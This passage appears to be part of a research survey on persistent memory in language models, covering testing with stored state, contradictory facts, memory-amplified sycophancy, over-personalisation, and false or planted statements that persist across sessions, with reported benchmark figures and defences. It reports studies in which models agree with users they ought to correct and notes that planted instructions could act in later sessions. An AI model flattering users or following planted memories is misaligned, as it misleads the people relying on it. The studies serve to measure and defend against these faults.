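The main arguments for vectors are that they are fast when a question arrives and do better than text on implied preferences. But a system that uses vectors must still store the text if users are to delete single facts. Kfir and Kfir reached the same conclusion for attention caches. A company may prefer to discard the conversations and keep only the state, perhaps to reassure its users. It could then delete everything on request, but it couldn't delete one remark without deleting the rest of the user's memory.

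## How does the model's behaviour change when information persists?

A language model without memory assigns the same probabilities to its possible answers whenever it receives the same prompt. A model with memory also computes its answer from its stored state, so the same prompt can get a different reply next week without any retraining. Lei and colleagues describe this in δ-mem, where the trained parameters stay fixed but steer the model differently depending on the history. A test with an empty memory therefore covers only how the model treats a new user.

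### Testing a model that has a past

Testers normally reset a language model before each question. With a memory attached, asking a question can change the state. LiveMem and the per-token version of δ-mem write every token they process, including the test question, so in a 500-question test the last answer may depend on the 499 questions before it. To prevent this, the tester has to save a copy of the state and reload it before each question. Reproducing a strange answer also requires the saved state, because the prompt alone may produce an ordinary reply.

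The tester also has to choose which states to load, and no test can cover every possible history. Suppose 1% of users' states lead to a harmful answer. A test with the histories of 38 users, the number in one study below, would miss it 68% of the time, since $0.99^{38} \approx 0.68$. The tester would need about 300 histories for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Comparing several states helps show what causes a change. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models the same questions under 13 conditions. Some conditions added a text profile of the user who fitted the question. Others added a different user's profile, or a long technical conversation with nothing personal in it. If only the matching profile changes the answers, the cause is the information about the user and not the extra text. The controls described earlier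 serve the same purpose for vector memories. Liu and colleagues used an empty state, and Park and colleagues used a state from a different history in their robot experiments.

### What the model gains

The clearest benefit is that a model can use a preference or need the question doesn't mention, as in *Memorilla*'s example of the user with iron-deficiency anaemia. The example comes from PersonalizationV4, a synthetic benchmark the team built, and it somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since Memorilla beat text search on that benchmark by less than one point.

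Memory can also help a model that always has its full history in the prompt. Memorilla trains its memory module for TextWorld, a text adventure in which a frozen Qwen3-4B explores up to 65 rooms and has 50 turns to complete a quest. The module adds eight memory tokens condensed from the agent's history. Average success on new games rose from 18.6% to 24.2%, and the share of games completed within three attempts rose from 25.0% to 37.5%. In one game, the agent without memory tokens walked back and forth between the same five rooms until it ran out of turns. With them, it backtracked briefly and then found the goal.

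Since both agents read the same history, the tokens can't have restored missing information. They may have made the important parts easier to use, or they may have given the agent a general habit, such as trying unvisited rooms. A test using tokens condensed from a different game would distinguish these explanations. The team notes that it used only one set of games with short episodes, so the result doesn't show that an agent can carry lessons from one task to another.

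### Facts that change

MemoryAgentBench includes questions about facts that a later statement contradicts, and every system does badly on them. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, accuracy ranges from 8.1% for Context2LoRA to 17.7% for the plain model given only recent text. LiveMem's write rule has separate gates for erasing and writing, but it scores 17.5%, so its state adds nothing on these questions.

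Lei and colleagues used the same part of the benchmark under different conditions. Plain Qwen3-4B scored 14.4%, and the best version of δ-mem, with four states per layer, scored 17.0%. Context2LoRA, whose weights don't change during use, scored 17.8%, so a system can gain this much without tracking any update.

Text memories have the same difficulty. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven text-memory systems on conversations in which a user's preference changes, and recorded which versions of the preference each system retrieved. When Mem0 retrieved only the new version, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time. When Mem0 retrieved both, which happened in two thirds of cases, accuracy fell to 26%. With A-Mem, which retrieved both versions in 99% of cases, accuracy was 24%. The model often followed the old preference even when the new one was also retrieved.

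A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 77.7% of these questions correctly when it read the whole conversation, compared with 27.8% for Qwen3-8B. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell to 56.9% with Mem0 and 51.4% with LightMem, so these two systems removed information that the model could have used, such as the order of the statements.

A vector state that replaces old values would prevent this mistake, because the model would never see both versions. This works only if the write rule gives "I like reading" and "I've given up reading for hiking" nearly the same key. The scores on conflicting facts suggest that current write rules seldom do this, or that the model can't read the result.

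### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users it ought to correct. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 measure whether stored information strengthens this tendency, and all six use text memory.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversation histories from 38 students at American colleges, who each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had blamed the writer. Each description ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint at any fault by the writer. The models answered without context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a text profile based on that conversation.

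| Model | Sycophantic replies without context (%) | Change with the conversation (points) | Change with the profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | not significant | not significant |

For three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile matters more than the information in it. They also conclude that tests without context may seriously underestimate sycophancy in real use.

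In a second task, two of the models explained political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversation. In those cases, the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect. They wrote 3,298 messages for the simulated users of PersonaMem-v2 and counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised the failure rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using a different user's profile had little effect on the rate.

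The profile raised the failure rate less when it was further from the message. With 32,000 tokens of technical conversation between them, the failure rate was 2.42 points above the rate without any context. The technical conversation alone lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so the profile still added 3.87 points. Personal conversation without a profile raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when it came from a different user. Models therefore seem to react to the personal tone of a conversation as well as to facts about the user.

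Vector memories may well have this problem too, because they keep a general impression of a history better than its details. RPMem's LoRA is also trained to reproduce the answers that Qwen3-8B gives after reading a session, so if reading makes Qwen3-8B more agreeable, the LoRA will probably learn that as well. Reading did make Qwen3-8B more agreeable in tests by Xiang and colleagues, where its accuracy on factual questions fell from 49.1% without any history to 30.6% after reading a conversation that contained a misleading personal remark.

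The weakening with distance may not carry over to a vector memory. A profile in the prompt competes for attention with everything after it, whereas a vector state enters the computation again at every token. None of the six studies tested a vector memory, so both points are predictions.

### Personal details in the wrong place

A model can also use correct information about a user where it has no place. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, define over-personalisation as three faults: mentioning personal details that the question doesn't call for, giving much the same reply to different questions, and agreeing too readily. To score repetition, they convert a model's $N$ replies into vectors $e_i$ and subtract the average similarity between pairs from 1:

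$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Identical replies score 0, and more varied ones score higher.

The researchers built 1,700 test cases from LoCoMo's conversations and ran each model with and without text memory. Memory lowered the average score by between 26.2% and 61.1%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model without memory has nothing personal to mention and so scores close to 100 for not bringing up personal information when it shouldn't. The scores for agreeing with the user make a fairer comparison. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting a user's factual errors fell from 81.0 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with the four memory methods.

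Better recall did not prevent these faults. With GPT-4o mini, the MEMOS system answered 77.9% of LoCoMo's questions correctly, compared with 48.7% for plain text search, but its over-personalisation score was worse (41.9 against 56.0). Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems returned notes even when the question was unrelated to the history, and that the models gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each question token.

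*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 4 to 16 text memories in the system prompt. In 200 of the tests, some of the memories came from an unrelated area of the user's life, such as school experiences when the question was about health. These memories distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases. In another 200 tests, the memories contained a belief or trait of the user and the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rate on these tests was 97.8%.

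These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search procedure that favoured test cases on which models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was bad. The differences between models are more informative. With unrelated memories, GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of cases and a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights failed in 91%. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the memories between test cases, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer, which shows that particular combinations of memory and question cause most of the failures.

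They also tried filtering the memories before the model received them. The strictest filter kept only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded 60%. It cut failures with unrelated memories from 50% to 0% and sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%. But on the 100 tests where the model needed a memory, failures rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter had removed almost all the useful memories. Having a second language model pick the memories lowered failures with unrelated memories from 50% to 31%, raised failures on the tests that needed a memory from 19% to 27%, and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

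A fixed-size vector state doesn't allow this kind of filtering because it has no separate entries to remove. A builder can unload the whole memory, as Laguna and colleagues did with cartridges, but can't hold back a user's medical history while keeping their food preferences. Memorilla stores one row per document, so a filter could at least drop whole documents.

### False statements that stay in memory

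A false statement, whether a mistake or planted, normally affects only the conversation in which it appears. Once stored in memory, it can also affect answers in later sessions, when nobody mentions it and the user may have forgotten it. Similarly, the model may follow a planted instruction long after the session that contained it.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured how users' honest mistakes affect text memory. They took 598 questions with known answers in science, medicine and everyday morality. For each, one model played a user who held a plausible misconception and another played the assistant. The answering model later received the question alone, with the earlier conversation, or with a memory system's notes on that conversation. The main measure was the share of answers that were right without history but switched to the user's wrong choice when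 the conversation or notes were added.

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched away from 5.7% of its right answers when it read the full conversation, compared with 41.2% when it read Mem0's notes. With two other commercial systems, MemOS and Zep, the figures were 34.3% and 18.1%. The model switched much less often on the science and medical questions, at 1.1% with the full conversation and no more than 3.7% with any of the systems.

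Notes do more harm than the original conversation because they leave out the assistant's side. Mem0 averaged 1.3 notes per conversation, mostly about what the user believed. When the simulated assistant argued against the misconception instead of supporting it, Mem0's switch rate hardly changed (42.1% against 43.7%), while Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. The way the prompt presents the text also matters. GPT-5.2 switched on 21.4% of moral questions when given the original conversation under the prompt normally used for memories, and on 12.6% when given it with a minimal prompt.

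Memory can also pass on users' correct beliefs. When the user was right and the model had been wrong, the model switched to the correct answer on about 87% of moral questions with Mem0 and MemOS. This figure is based on very few cases, because GPT-5.2 gets only about ten of the 200 moral questions wrong on its own. The rate was roughly 40% on science and medicine questions.

Bensal and colleagues then tested three defences on Mem0. As a check on ordinary recall, they also ran a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo.

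| Defence | Switched on moral questions (%) | Switched on science and medicine (%) | LoCoMo accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| Warn the model that memories may be wrong | 26.5 | 2.4 | 72.6 |
| Take notes on the assistant's messages too | 20.3 | 2.2 | 75.2 |
| Store a summary of the conversation instead | 12.8 | 1.3 | 75.7 |

Both changes to what the system stores worked better than the warning, and neither reduced recall. With the second defence, however, the notes often recorded the assistant's correction as part of the user's own opinion. The summaries have no way to reconcile old and new information, so the researchers expect them to get worse as a history grows. Even with the best defence, the switch rate was more than twice the 5.7% that GPT-5.2 showed with the plain conversation.

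Warnings had mixed results elsewhere too. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only where appropriate, its accuracy on questions where a memory contradicted the evidence rose by 31.6 points with the full conversation and by 9.8 with A-Mem, but its accuracy on questions that called for personal advice fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points. According to Xiang and colleagues, the question reinforced answers that the memories had already shaped instead of making the model reconsider how it had used those memories.

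Harmful notes are also hard to spot in advance. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the question and the notes, which answers would switch from right to wrong. Most scored below 0.7 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

All of these defences were tested on users' sincere misconceptions. An attacker can word a planted statement to get past a defence, so the figures are at best an upper limit on how well these defences would work against attacks.

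Vector memories may have an advantage over text memories because their write rules usually process the assistant's replies along with the user's messages, so a correction at least reaches the state. The state may still lose part of it, since a state can keep the topic of a remark and lose the opinion, as Jumle found with the user who couldn't stand jazz. A warning would probably help less than it does with text, because it tells the model to distrust a labelled block of text, and a vector state has no label that the model can recognise. A user can find a planted note in a text memory by reading the list, but nobody can see a planted statement in a vector state, and removing it means replaying the remaining conversation.

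### Drift over long use

None of these six studies shows whether such effects build up over months. The longest, by Jain and colleagues, covers two weeks, and the others use simulated histories. There is reason to expect some build-up in designs that store the model's own replies, because each agreeable reply goes into the state and makes the next one slightly more agreeable.

A simple model shows when this gets out of hand. Let $a_t$ be the strength of the tendency in the state after turn $t$, $\gamma$ the share that survives each turn, $u$ what the user's messages add, and $c$ how strongly the model's own replies feed the tendency back:

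$$a_t = (\gamma + c)\,a_{t-1} + u$$

If the decay $\gamma$ and the feedback $c$ sum to less than 1, the tendency settles at $u/(1-\gamma-c)$. With Jeong's decay of 0.95, that is $20u$ without feedback and $50u$ with a feedback of 0.03. At a feedback of 0.05 or more, the tendency keeps growing until something else limits it, such as the rescaling in the Hebbian design. A long-term memory needs to forget slowly, so less feedback is enough to cause this growth. In a memory that kept 99.9% per turn, a feedback of 0.001 would be enough.

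Leaving the assistant's replies out of the memory would break this loop, but it would also discard the assistant's corrections, and the loss of such corrections made Mem0's notes so harmful. A builder who keeps the replies can check for drift by saving a copy of the state every month and testing each copy with the same questions.
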